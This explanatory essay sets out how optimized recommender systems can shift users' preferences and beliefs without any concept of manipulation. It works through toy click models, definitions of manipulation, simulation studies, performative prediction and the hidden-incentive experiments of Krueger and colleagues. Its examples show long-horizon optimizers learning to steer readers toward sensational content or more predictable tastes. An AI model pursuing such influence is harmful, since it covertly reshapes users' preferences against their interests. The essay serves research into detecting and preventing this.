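# How Optimizers Change Human Beliefs and Preferences Without a Concept of Manipulation

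## What it means to influence people without a concept of manipulation

Many AI systems choose what people see next, and engineers train most of them to raise a number such as clicks, minutes watched or favorable ratings. Some of these systems change the people who use them. Someone who opens a news app every day for a year may end up with different tastes, different beliefs or a shorter temper, and the change may have raised the number. This can happen even when no engineer wanted it and nothing inside the system corresponds to the idea of manipulation. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have argued since the late 2010s about how it happens and what would prevent it.

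The most familiar case is the recommender system, software that chooses which items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. A video site may have millions of clips and room for ten on the screen. The recommender uses its record of a user (past clicks, viewing times, the behavior of similar users) to score each candidate clip, for example by the probability of a click, and shows the clips with the highest scores. It then adds the user's response to the record. These measured responses are usually called engagement. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) gives the example of a person who clicks on and watches enough political videos and should therefore expect a feed full of politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* stresses that a feed's effects also depend on how users and content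 creators adapt to the software.

Engineers usually leave the scoring rule to an optimizer, which is any process that adjusts a system to raise a score. Gradient descent changes the system's internal settings in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. A company that runs five versions of its feed side by side and keeps the one with the most watch time is also running an optimizer, even if no version learns anything. When the reward counts clicks, a click adds the same amount whether the reader was curious, furious or half asleep, and no step in training checks which.

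A system's choices depend on how many future steps its score counts. A myopic system is trained to maximize only the immediate response, so at step 1 it picks the item with the highest expected clicks at that step, *r*₁. A long-horizon system is trained to maximize the sum of clicks over many steps, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, where *n* is the horizon. If an item shown today had no effect on what the reader clicks tomorrow, the two systems would make the same choices, because each term in the sum would depend only on the item shown at that step. Their choices can differ only when items affect later clicks, which in a feed mostly happens by changing the reader.

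### Ten steps of news

Suppose a feed shows one reader one item per step, either varied news or sensational news. The probability that the reader clicks a varied item stays at 0.5. The probability that the reader clicks a sensational item starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time one is shown, up to 0.8.

| Step | Click probability if every item is sensational | Expected clicks so far, sensational | Expected clicks so far, varied |
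|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 clicks for varied news with 0.3 for sensational news and shows varied news. The reader doesn't change, so it makes the same choice at every step. An optimizer with a ten-step horizon compares totals of 5.0 and 6.5 and shows sensational news, accepting fewer clicks for the first two steps in return for more from the fourth step on. Mixing the two doesn't help, because swapping in a single varied item lowers the total to 6.2. The two options tie at a horizon of five steps, while varied news wins at four and sensational news at six. Many real systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount later clicks, multiplying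 their value by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. In this example, sensational news wins when that factor is above about 0.71.

The ten-step optimizer needs a table of click rates to find this plan. The table has six rows, for readers who have seen zero, one, two, three, four, or at least five sensational items, and two columns, one for each kind of news. Showing a sensational item moves the reader down a row. The optimizer can then find the plan by arithmetic, and the result would be the same if the two kinds of news were labeled A and B. A cruder optimizer could do without the table. There are 1,024 possible ten-item schedules, and a company with enough readers could try them all and keep the one that gets the most clicks.

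This toy example exaggerates the effect of a headline, since no single headline moves a real reader by ten percentage points. But it shows that a myopically trained feed can also change a reader's preferences. Suppose the myopic feed happens to show three sensational items, perhaps because its engineers make it occasionally try things at random. The reader's click rate on sensational news is now 0.6, so sensational news wins the myopic comparison, and the feed keeps showing it, which raises the rate to 0.8. The reader ends up with the same preferences as under the ten-step optimizer, but only the ten-step training selected the feed for changing them. In the myopic feed, the change was a by-product of optimizing for one click at a time.

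### Three things a system might represent

The same table could describe a pupil choosing between two exercises. B is a hard mathematics exercise that the pupil usually skips at first but becomes more willing to try after each attempt, and A is an easy puzzle. With the same numbers and the same optimizer's plan, most people would call the result good teaching.

Here, a system represents something if it has an internal variable that tracks that thing and affects what the system does. A system might represent the user's changeable state, the category of manipulation, or an objective that penalizes manipulation, and it can have one of these without the others. The claim that a system does or does not "represent" manipulation is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which one we mean.

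The row number in the click table is a variable for the user's changeable state. It tracks how far the reader has moved, and the ten-step plan depends on it. Trained networks can acquire such variables without anyone designing them in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites agents trained to play capture-the-flag whose internal activity came to reflect the status of the flag, and language models that learned to model a game board from transcripts of the game alone. A large recommender could plausibly come to track its users' moods in the same way, if moods help to predict clicks. Its variables need not match the ones humans use, though. The paper warns that a system may not distinguish a person's beliefs from their preferences, in which case its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind, even when it has that result. The row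 number doesn't make this distinction either. It records that the reader clicks more, but not whether the cause is a new taste, a habit or a piece of information.

A system has a concept of manipulation if some internal variable tracks whether an influence on a person is manipulative and could be used to sort actions. Such a variable would have to differ between the news feed and the mathematics tutor. Nothing in the click table can distinguish them, because all its numbers are the same in both cases. A language model trained on novels and web pages may well have something close to the concept, since its training data contain many examples of people manipulating each other. Having the concept would not by itself ensure that the model avoids manipulating people.

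That depends on an objective that penalizes manipulation. A crude one penalizes influence of any kind. Suppose the news feed's objective subtracts a penalty for each 0.1 rise in the reader's click rate. The all-sensational run causes five rises, so a penalty of more than 0.3 clicks per rise brings its total below 5.0, and the optimizer goes back to varied news. This penalty needs only the variable for the user's state, but it would also stop the mathematics tutor. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to proposals that treat all intentional influence as manipulative, since a system that chooses the order of exercises to improve learning is useless if it may not change what students believe. An objective that penalizes the feed but not the tutor has to use the concept of manipulation, or a substitute that people supply.

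The myopic feed, as long as nothing jogs it, leaves its reader alone and has none of the three.

### Four axes of manipulation

Whether the ten-step feed manipulates its reader depends on how manipulation is defined. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the definitions and found that they vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A behavior is incentivized when it would raise the training score, whether or not the system learns it. The ten-step feed has an incentive to change its reader because the item shown affects the reader's state, which affects later clicks. Researchers draw such paths in causal influence diagrams. Under one-step training, no path to the score passes through the reader's later state. The incentive also depends on how strongly the system can influence people. If each sensational item raised the click rate by 0.04 instead of 0.1, ten of them would get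 4.8 clicks and the incentive would disappear. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for the behavior. A system with too little data or capacity may never find the higher-scoring strategy, and a language model may copy manipulative phrasing from its training text without being rewarded for its effect on the reader.

Carroll and colleagues explicitly define intent without making claims about minds or moral status. A system intends a behavior if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They cite a more exact definition by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. Even the optimizer with the click table meets all four conditions when the result is that the reader ends up in the bottom row. It could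 have shown varied news instead, the row number registers the result, the table gives the next row for each item, and the benefit is 1.5 clicks. By this definition, the optimizer intends to change the reader, but it does not intend the change as manipulation because it has no concept of manipulation.

The company that tried all 1,024 schedules is a harder case, because its finished feed plays a fixed list and makes no predictions. Carroll and colleagues mention another test, from Kenton and colleagues, of whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If sensational items stopped changing the reader, a run of only sensational items would earn just 3.0 clicks, and an optimizer with an updated table would return to varied news. The fixed list would stay the same until somebody repeated the search. Any intent therefore lies in the search, and perhaps in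 the people who ordered it.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them, so it depends largely on what the person knows. A feed can be covert without concealing anything, because the reader sees the headlines but not the table. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, since people who know about an influence are open to persuasion if they assent to it and face coercion if they don't. Covertness is hard to measure because asking users whether a feed changed them encourages them to say yes, and the engineers may not understand the feed's strategy either.

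Whether a system harms people also has to be judged from outside the system. Under a definition by Richens and colleagues, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The comparison is easy in the toy case, where a reader who sees only varied news stays at 0.3. But real people change anyway, often for the better, and it is unclear whether "without the recommender" means random items, newest items first, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all. Someone also has to judge whether a reader at 0.8 is worse off or just more entertained.

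A system with no concept of manipulation can therefore meet all four conditions, if intent is meant in the thin sense. Training sets the incentive, a plan based on click rates counts as intent, and the user's ignorance and losses meet the other two conditions.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Many philosophers would not accept the thin meaning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. They argue that the attempt to stay hidden is central, since persuasion and coercion happen in the open, whereas people who discover they have been manipulated feel played. By that definition, the ten-step feed does not manipulate its reader, even if it intends to change them, because it does not try to hide its influence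 from the reader, who is simply unaware of it. A company that knew what its feed was doing and kept quiet could count as manipulative.

Marcia Baron's account of manipulation requires much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* quotes her view that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how, and need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne supports the point with the case of Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty and are plausibly a manipulative attempt to do so, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children also pose a problem for more demanding theories, since they can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans about other minds.

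The ten-step feed fits Baron's description better than Susser's because it is optimized for clicks, regardless of how it gets them. The fit is imperfect, since calling a person reckless usually implies that they could have heeded the risk, and a click table cannot consider risks.

The encyclopedia discusses almost exactly this case, in which an algorithm tries variations of a platform's interface, keeps those that increase some target behavior, and ends up with influences we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One possible answer is that the algorithm can manipulate because manipulation doesn't require intent, and another is that intent is required, which rules the algorithm out. Some philosophers take a middle position, that technologies manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for how one's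 influence works, which would let the algorithm itself count as manipulative. One can also blame the designers for taking too little care.

Recent working definitions of manipulation in AI mostly still include some form of purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal. A click optimizer might satisfy this second definition.

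European law has moved further from requiring intent. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whether distorting people's behavior is the objective or only the effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behavior, and legislators added systems that merely have that effect during drafting. The Act still requires a technique to be "purposefully" manipulative, unless it is subliminal or deceptive. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, nonetheless extend the ban to systems that manipulate without any human intending it, such as those that learn manipulative techniques from training data or game human feedback. The guidelines exempt behavior that is "merely incidental"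 if the provider took suitable precautions against likely harm.

Much of this dispute is about blame. It makes sense to ask about intent when deciding whom to blame, but intent is less useful for predicting which systems will change people. Dropping intent altogether, though, can mean treating very different systems the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying actions at random, once does something covert, harmful and profitable. It seems wrong to equate that system with one that does the same thing every day because it is profitable. The two differ in whether training selected the behavior for its effect on people, and researchers can investigate that without first settling what "manipulation" means.

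### Where the worry came from

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) gave an early and explicit statement of the problem in *Unknowable Manipulators*. They treated the software behind a social network's feed as a reinforcement learner. Its state includes what is on the screen and an estimate of the user's mental state, its actions are pieces of content, its reward stands for profit or time on the site, and its policy is the strategy it learns for choosing content in each state. Their main analogy was an Atari boxing game in which a trained system had learned to guarantee a win by trapping its opponent in a corner. They argued that a feed with many users to test on and quick feedback might find similar weaknesses in people.

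Their examples show how indirect such a strategy could be. A bar owner who wants to sell more drinks can ask customers to buy them, put up advertisements, or hand out free, heavily salted snacks. A feed that sells energy drinks can advertise them to a student at an hour when the student is tired or, over a longer period, show content that keeps the student up at night. The bar owner understands thirst, but an optimizer that adjusted the snacks to increase drink sales would keep the salt because sales went up, without needing any concept of thirst.

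Albanie and colleagues define manipulation as the art of deliberately influencing behavior to benefit some objective, yet they expect strategies to arise that no operator intended. These claims are consistent only if "deliberately" means something like "selected because it served the objective". Their argument also relies heavily on an analogy with Atari games, but people are less predictable and less patient than an Atari opponent, which follows fixed rules and will play millions of rounds.

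Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to many more readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a system that maximizes clicks does better by changing people's preferences than by showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Ashton and Franklin say that their 2022 paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, grew out of his discussion of recommenders.

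A feed can get more clicks from a reader whose interests are easier to predict. Suppose a reader wants politics on half of all days and sport on the rest, and nothing in the record shows which day is which. A feed that offers one item a day can get a click half the time at best. If the same reader comes to want politics every day, the feed can get a click every day. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If so, a click maximizer could get more clicks by making readers' views more extreme.

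Russell wrote that the algorithm learns to do this "like any rational entity", which assumes that training gives credit for later clicks and that the optimizer can find the strategy amid everything else that affects those clicks. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that quotes the passage at length, accepts the principle for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubts that it describes current ones. The post also separates changing what people want from telling them something new. A viewer who discovers a channel will click on its later videos, and a click log may look the same whether or not the viewer's tastes have shifted.

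If Russell is even partly right, ordinary optimization will find ways of changing people wherever doing so improves the objective, and a system with no variable for manipulation can't distinguish those ways from other ways of improving it. Many people draw from this the strong conclusion that an AI will avoid manipulating people only if it represents non-manipulation and actively pursues it. On their view, it isn't enough that nobody built the system to manipulate people or that it has no concept of manipulation.

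## Recommenders that shift tastes while only predicting clicks

Some systems score higher when people change. A myopic recommender is trained only to predict the next click, so it isn't rewarded for changing anyone. It can still change people, because engineers keep retraining it on data that it helped to create.

In each round, the recommender shows items and records the responses. Engineers then retrain it on all the responses so far, and the next version shows more of whatever got clicks. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, and her first feed happens to contain four jazz tracks and one folk track. She plays two of the jazz tracks and skips the folk one. After retraining, the predicted rate is 50% for jazz and close to zero for folk, so her second feed is all jazz. The estimate for folk stays wrong because the recommender no longer shows her folk tracks and so gets no new data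 on them.

A listener who likes both jazz and another genre may play more jazz only because the system recommends it, or months of jazz may make her like it more. Either way, the next round of retraining treats the extra plays as a fact about her tastes. Computer scientists use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's data caused by its own outputs.

### Similar behavior from unchanged tastes

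Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the feedback loop with users whose tastes could not change. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. Every item had a fixed utility for each user, who could see about 98% of it in advance. At each step, the user picked one new item based on its visible utility and its place in the recommended list. Users chose the second item on the list over the first only if it appealed to them about 1.7 times as much.

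Four of the recommenders used common methods. One ranked items by overall popularity, one by how well an item's attributes matched the user's profile, one by the choices of the user's social contacts, and one by matrix factorization, which infers a short list of numbers for each user and each item from past choices. Two more were included for comparison, one ranking items at random and the other by the user's true utility.

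To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They calculated each pair's overlap by dividing the number of items both users had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They then compared this with the pair's overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes ought to overlap somewhat. When they trained each recommender only once, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. When they retrained at every step, all the methods except random ranking pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility had generally become more similar to the users they were paired with.

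Nobody's tastes changed in this simulation, so a log in which users grow more alike is weak evidence that their preferences have changed. It is also unclear whether retraining usually narrows what each person consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated periodic retraining on Amazon data and found that individual shoppers bought a wider range of things while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used retail and music data and again found that individuals could diversify as they followed more recommendations. Collective demand often concentrated further on popular items, but the effect varied with the recommender and the market.

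### Interests that reinforce themselves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests change as they respond to recommendations. A user has an interest *μ* in each item and clicks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)), so an interest of 0 means an even chance. A click changes the interest by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the other direction. For about half the items, a click raises interest. Interest in these items tends to rise when the chance of a click is above even and fall when it is below. With the largest step used, 0.01, a user who starts at an even chance needs about 300 more clicks than refusals to reach a 95% chance of clicking such an item.

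Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Let *μ*₀ be the list of starting interests and *μ*ₜ the list at step *t*. Under weak degeneracy, the distance ‖*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀‖ exceeds every bound at some time (its limit superior is infinite). Under strong degeneracy, the distance tends to infinity, so it eventually stays above any bound. They proved that weak degeneracy follows if the recommender keeps showing an item and the user's interest always has some chance of rising above a certain threshold and some chance of falling below it. For strong degeneracy, they also require that steps be limited in size and that, far from the threshold, the average outward push stay above some fixed amount.

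People may not meet even these mild-sounding conditions. In a simpler version of the model, the next interest is (1 + *k*)*μ* + *b*, where *μ* is the current interest. If *k* lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the recommender shows the item. A listener who tires of a song after the fiftieth play is closer to this case, and no recommender would make her interest grow or fall without limit.

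For users whose interests do reinforce themselves, Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. In order of how fast interests degenerated, from fastest to slowest, they were:

| Recommender | How it chooses items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Shows the items whose clicks raise interest most, which maximizes clicks in the long run |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the highest |
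| Thompson sampling | Estimates click rates from responses and picks by random draws that reflect its uncertainty |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Estimates click rates and gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Ignores the user |

The Oracle is a perfect myopic recommender, yet its users' interests soon narrowed to the five items it kept showing. The Optimal Oracle moved interests much faster, and the difference is roughly the effect of selecting for influence in this model. Interests degenerated slowly even under random recommendations, because the tendency for interests to run away comes from the user.

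Better prediction did not protect users either, since the Oracle caused degeneration faster than both recommenders that had to learn from clicks. A little random noise made the Oracle's degeneration faster by helping it find items that reinforced themselves faster, while larger amounts slowed it down. The best remedy Jiang and colleagues found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to be recommended again and again forever. That stopped degeneration under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice, but not under either oracle.

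*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this model for treating items as unrelated, when a real recommender infers that a user who likes one crime drama may like another. The paper instead studies matrix factorization, in which the system keeps a list of numbers *u* for the user and *x* for each item, multiplies them to get a score, and converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. Users are slightly more likely to like high-scoring items than the system predicts, and slightly less likely to like low-scoring ones, because their tastes drift towards its predictions.

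Suppose the system predicts a 70% chance that a user will like crime dramas, when the true chance is 73%. An update moves the prediction towards 73%, but by then the user likes crime dramas even more, so the prediction is again too low. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has only one fixed point, where the user's preference vector *u* is all zeros and the user is indifferent to everything. From any other start, *u* gets longer at every update, provided the items differ enough from one another. In simulations based on MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo song ratings, the chance of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1, and the system increasingly recommended items that resembled its first guess about the user.

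Much of this result follows from how the model defines the user. It assumes that people's tastes go beyond the system's predictions even for items they have never seen, which is a strong claim about psychology. The proof adds that an accurate, constantly updated predictor does not stop such a user's tastes from drifting.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test at Facebook, on users who had seen a lot of videos with borderline nudity, averaging more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a control group of the same size kept the normal feed. The treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test did not measure anyone's tastes. But if showing these users so much of this content had been a good way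 to increase engagement, showing them less should have lowered it, at least in the short run.

### Following a population and steering it

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general theory of models whose predictions affect what they predict. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. The loss ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's error on one piece of data *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

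PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The settings *θ* appear in both the error and the data distribution, but ordinary retraining varies them only in the error. It takes the data that arose under the current model *θ*ₜ and picks the *θ* with the lowest average loss on them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that arise under it returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

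Their biased coin example also applies to a feed. Suppose the feed predicts that sports fans will click a clip with probability 0.5 + *θ* and other readers with probability 0.5 − *θ*. Because the feed treats people according to its predictions, fans actually click with probability 0.7 + 0.2*θ* and the others with probability 0.3 − 0.2*θ*. Retraining then replaces *θ* with 0.2 + 0.2*θ*. The performative risk under squared error is 0.25 − 0.4*θ* + 0.6*θ*².

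| Model | *θ* | Predicted click rate of fans | Actual click rate of fans | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| Trained once | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining raises the fans' click rate from 70% to 75%, but no round of training rewards the model for the increase. Each round only fits the model to clicks from users whom the previous version has already changed, until its predictions match their behavior.

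The optimal model's prediction for fans is off by almost seven percentage points, but it still has the lower average error. Its exaggerated predictions push fans towards always clicking and other readers towards never clicking. Stuart Russell's worry that recommenders make users more predictable therefore applies even to a model with one parameter. An optimizer that minimized performative risk would be rewarded for changing the readers.

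Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the performative risk into these two parts, which they call learning and steering. Suppose the company switches from the stable model to the optimal one. Before readers react, the switch raises the error by 0.0069. Their reaction then lowers it by 0.0111, for a net reduction of 0.0042. *Performative Power* (2022) describes the same split as optimizing on historical data versus optimizing over what would follow from each possible choice.

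Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the sports example, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 0.25 to 0.05 to 0.01. If people react too sharply, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining jumps between 1 and 0 forever.

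Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where *ε* is small enough for retraining to converge, yet the resulting model has the highest possible performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that arise there never provide evidence against the model. Accuracy on existing users can also be misleading. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyze a worst case in which the people in a model's sample fulfill its predictions while the wider population defies them.

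Finding an optimal model is usually much harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste, et al., 2026) explains that a team can check stability with data from one model, but to confirm an optimum it has to compare every model on the population that model would create. Companies do a small version of this when they test several feeds side by side. If the test lasts long enough for the feeds to change their users, choosing a winner rewards those changes, even when each feed is myopic. An engineer could therefore remove the incentive to change users from training and bring it back in the product test.

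The basic theory assumes that people respond to the current model as if they had never encountered an earlier one, but a reader's tastes also depend on what last year's feed showed them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions that account for this memory. Kalimeris and colleagues note that many matrix factorization systems don't meet the theory's conditions, which is why their own model can drift forever while the sports example settles at 0.25.

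### A sleep campaign that retrained a live feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied the loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared.

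Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated group and 2% of the controls received a reminder. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the effect on total use had faded after about six weeks.

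The feeds changed too. The share of gaming videos among recommendations rose by 3.9% relative to the control group's and stayed that much higher on average over the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment before the experiment.

Luo and colleagues call the mechanism forced exploration. On their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and never gathered the data to correct its estimate. The campaign supplied that data. After the boost ended, the recommender kept using what it had learned.

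The random assignment is strong evidence that a brief change in what people saw had lasting effects on their feeds. Two checks support this. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on the time users spent watching live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker, because Luo and colleagues could not directly observe how far the recommender's estimates were from users' tastes. They expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. That group did have the largest estimated shift, at 1.7%, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

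It is unclear whether anyone's tastes changed. The paper's formal model assumes a fixed preference that the platform gradually learns, so it cannot represent a change of taste. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching within categories, but acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform. The new mix of videos could reflect either old or new tastes, because a recommender that follows clicks adapts to both equally readily. People who had got used to staying up might also have been shown more of the videos the feed recommends at night, since its scores take the time of day into account. Testing for a change of taste would require a measure outside the feed, such as asking users to choose from the same set of options before and after the campaign.

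A campaign intended to encourage people to go to bed caused them to stay on the app later. The ranking scores that Luo and colleagues describe combine predictions of viewing time, likes, shares and similar actions, but don't include the viewer's sleep.

### Influence without an incentive

A recommender that only predicts clicks needs an estimate of a user's current tastes, such as the list *u* in matrix factorization. It doesn't need a forecast of how those tastes will change, a concept of manipulation, or an incentive to change anyone. In the models of Jiang and Kalimeris, the user's tastes change anyway, because the change depends on what the user sees, not on why the system chose it.

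Removing a recommender's incentive to change people removes the pressure to search for ways of doing so. The Optimal Oracle's lead over the Oracle suggests that removing the incentive is worthwhile, but users' preferences will still shift. In simulations comparing myopic and long-horizon recommenders, the myopic ones also shift preferences measurably, and in Jiang's model even random recommendations eventually do. A company that wants to know whether its feed is changing its users has to measure the users, because it can't tell from the training objective.

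## Experiments on hidden incentives to change users

A long product test can bring back the incentive to change users that myopic training removes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated a version of this effect in experiments small enough to work through by hand. The learners maximized immediate reward when they trained alone, but when a second optimizer selected among them, many began to accept less reward now for more later, even though the reward function had not changed. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had outlined the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

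### Changing the audience or its tastes

Many machine learning methods assume that a system has no influence on the data it receives. Distributional shift is any change in those data over time. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer driving will have to handle snowy roads in winter, whatever it predicts. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for changes that the system itself causes. Performative prediction is a special case, since ADS also covers systems that act without predicting anything. The term was later adopted in surveys of the field, such as *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), which lists ADS and incomplete training data as sources of distributional shift.

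Let *x* stand for the user and *y* for what that user clicks. Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of people who use the system. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), what a given user likes. For example, people are more likely to believe a fake story when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and they may also become more interested in similar stories.

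A recommender can become more accurate because the readers it predicts badly leave, or because the readers who stay become easier to predict. These two shifts are easy to confuse. A company that surveyed only its current readers could find that they had narrower tastes than last year's readers because those with broad tastes had left, even if no individual's tastes had changed.

ADS can also be exactly what the designers want. A collision alarm that works makes collisions rarer, which changes the data it receives.

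### Incentives that are present but hidden

An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the score. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

A familiar hidden incentive is to memorize the answers to a test. A model would score better if it fitted the test set, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. Similarly, a recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict. Training on one click at a time hides this incentive, because the score for each click doesn't depend on who visits next week. An optimizer that compares several recommenders after their audiences have changed may reveal it. Even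 then, the recommenders may not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to predict who will leave or because there are easier ways to score well.

Harmless behavior is therefore hard to interpret. The learning method may keep the incentive hidden from the learner, or the learner may be too weak to exploit it, in which case a bigger model could behave differently. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

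### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs. At each step it outputs two numbers, *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂, as predictions of two random targets, and its loss is the squared error. Both targets average zero, and the second always has variance 1. The first target is exactly zero if *ŷ*₂ was above 0.5 at the previous step, and otherwise it has variance *σ*².

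For any single step, the best prediction is zero for both targets. Predicting *p* for a target with mean 0 and variance *v* gives an expected squared error of *v* + *p*², so raising *ŷ*₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 costs about 0.25. At the next step it removes the first target's variance. A learner that keeps to one prediction has these expected errors once the state has settled:

| Prediction for the second target | Error on the first target | Error on the second target | Total per step |
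|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *σ*² | 1 | 1 + *σ*² |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The worse prediction therefore reduces the total error whenever *σ*² is greater than 0.25. If *σ*² is 1, it reduces it from 2 to 1.25 per step.

Gradient descent doesn't find this strategy. It changes *ŷ*₂ to reduce the current error, and the current error on the first target depends on the previous prediction, which the learner can no longer change. Each update therefore tends to pull *ŷ*₂ back towards zero. Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test.

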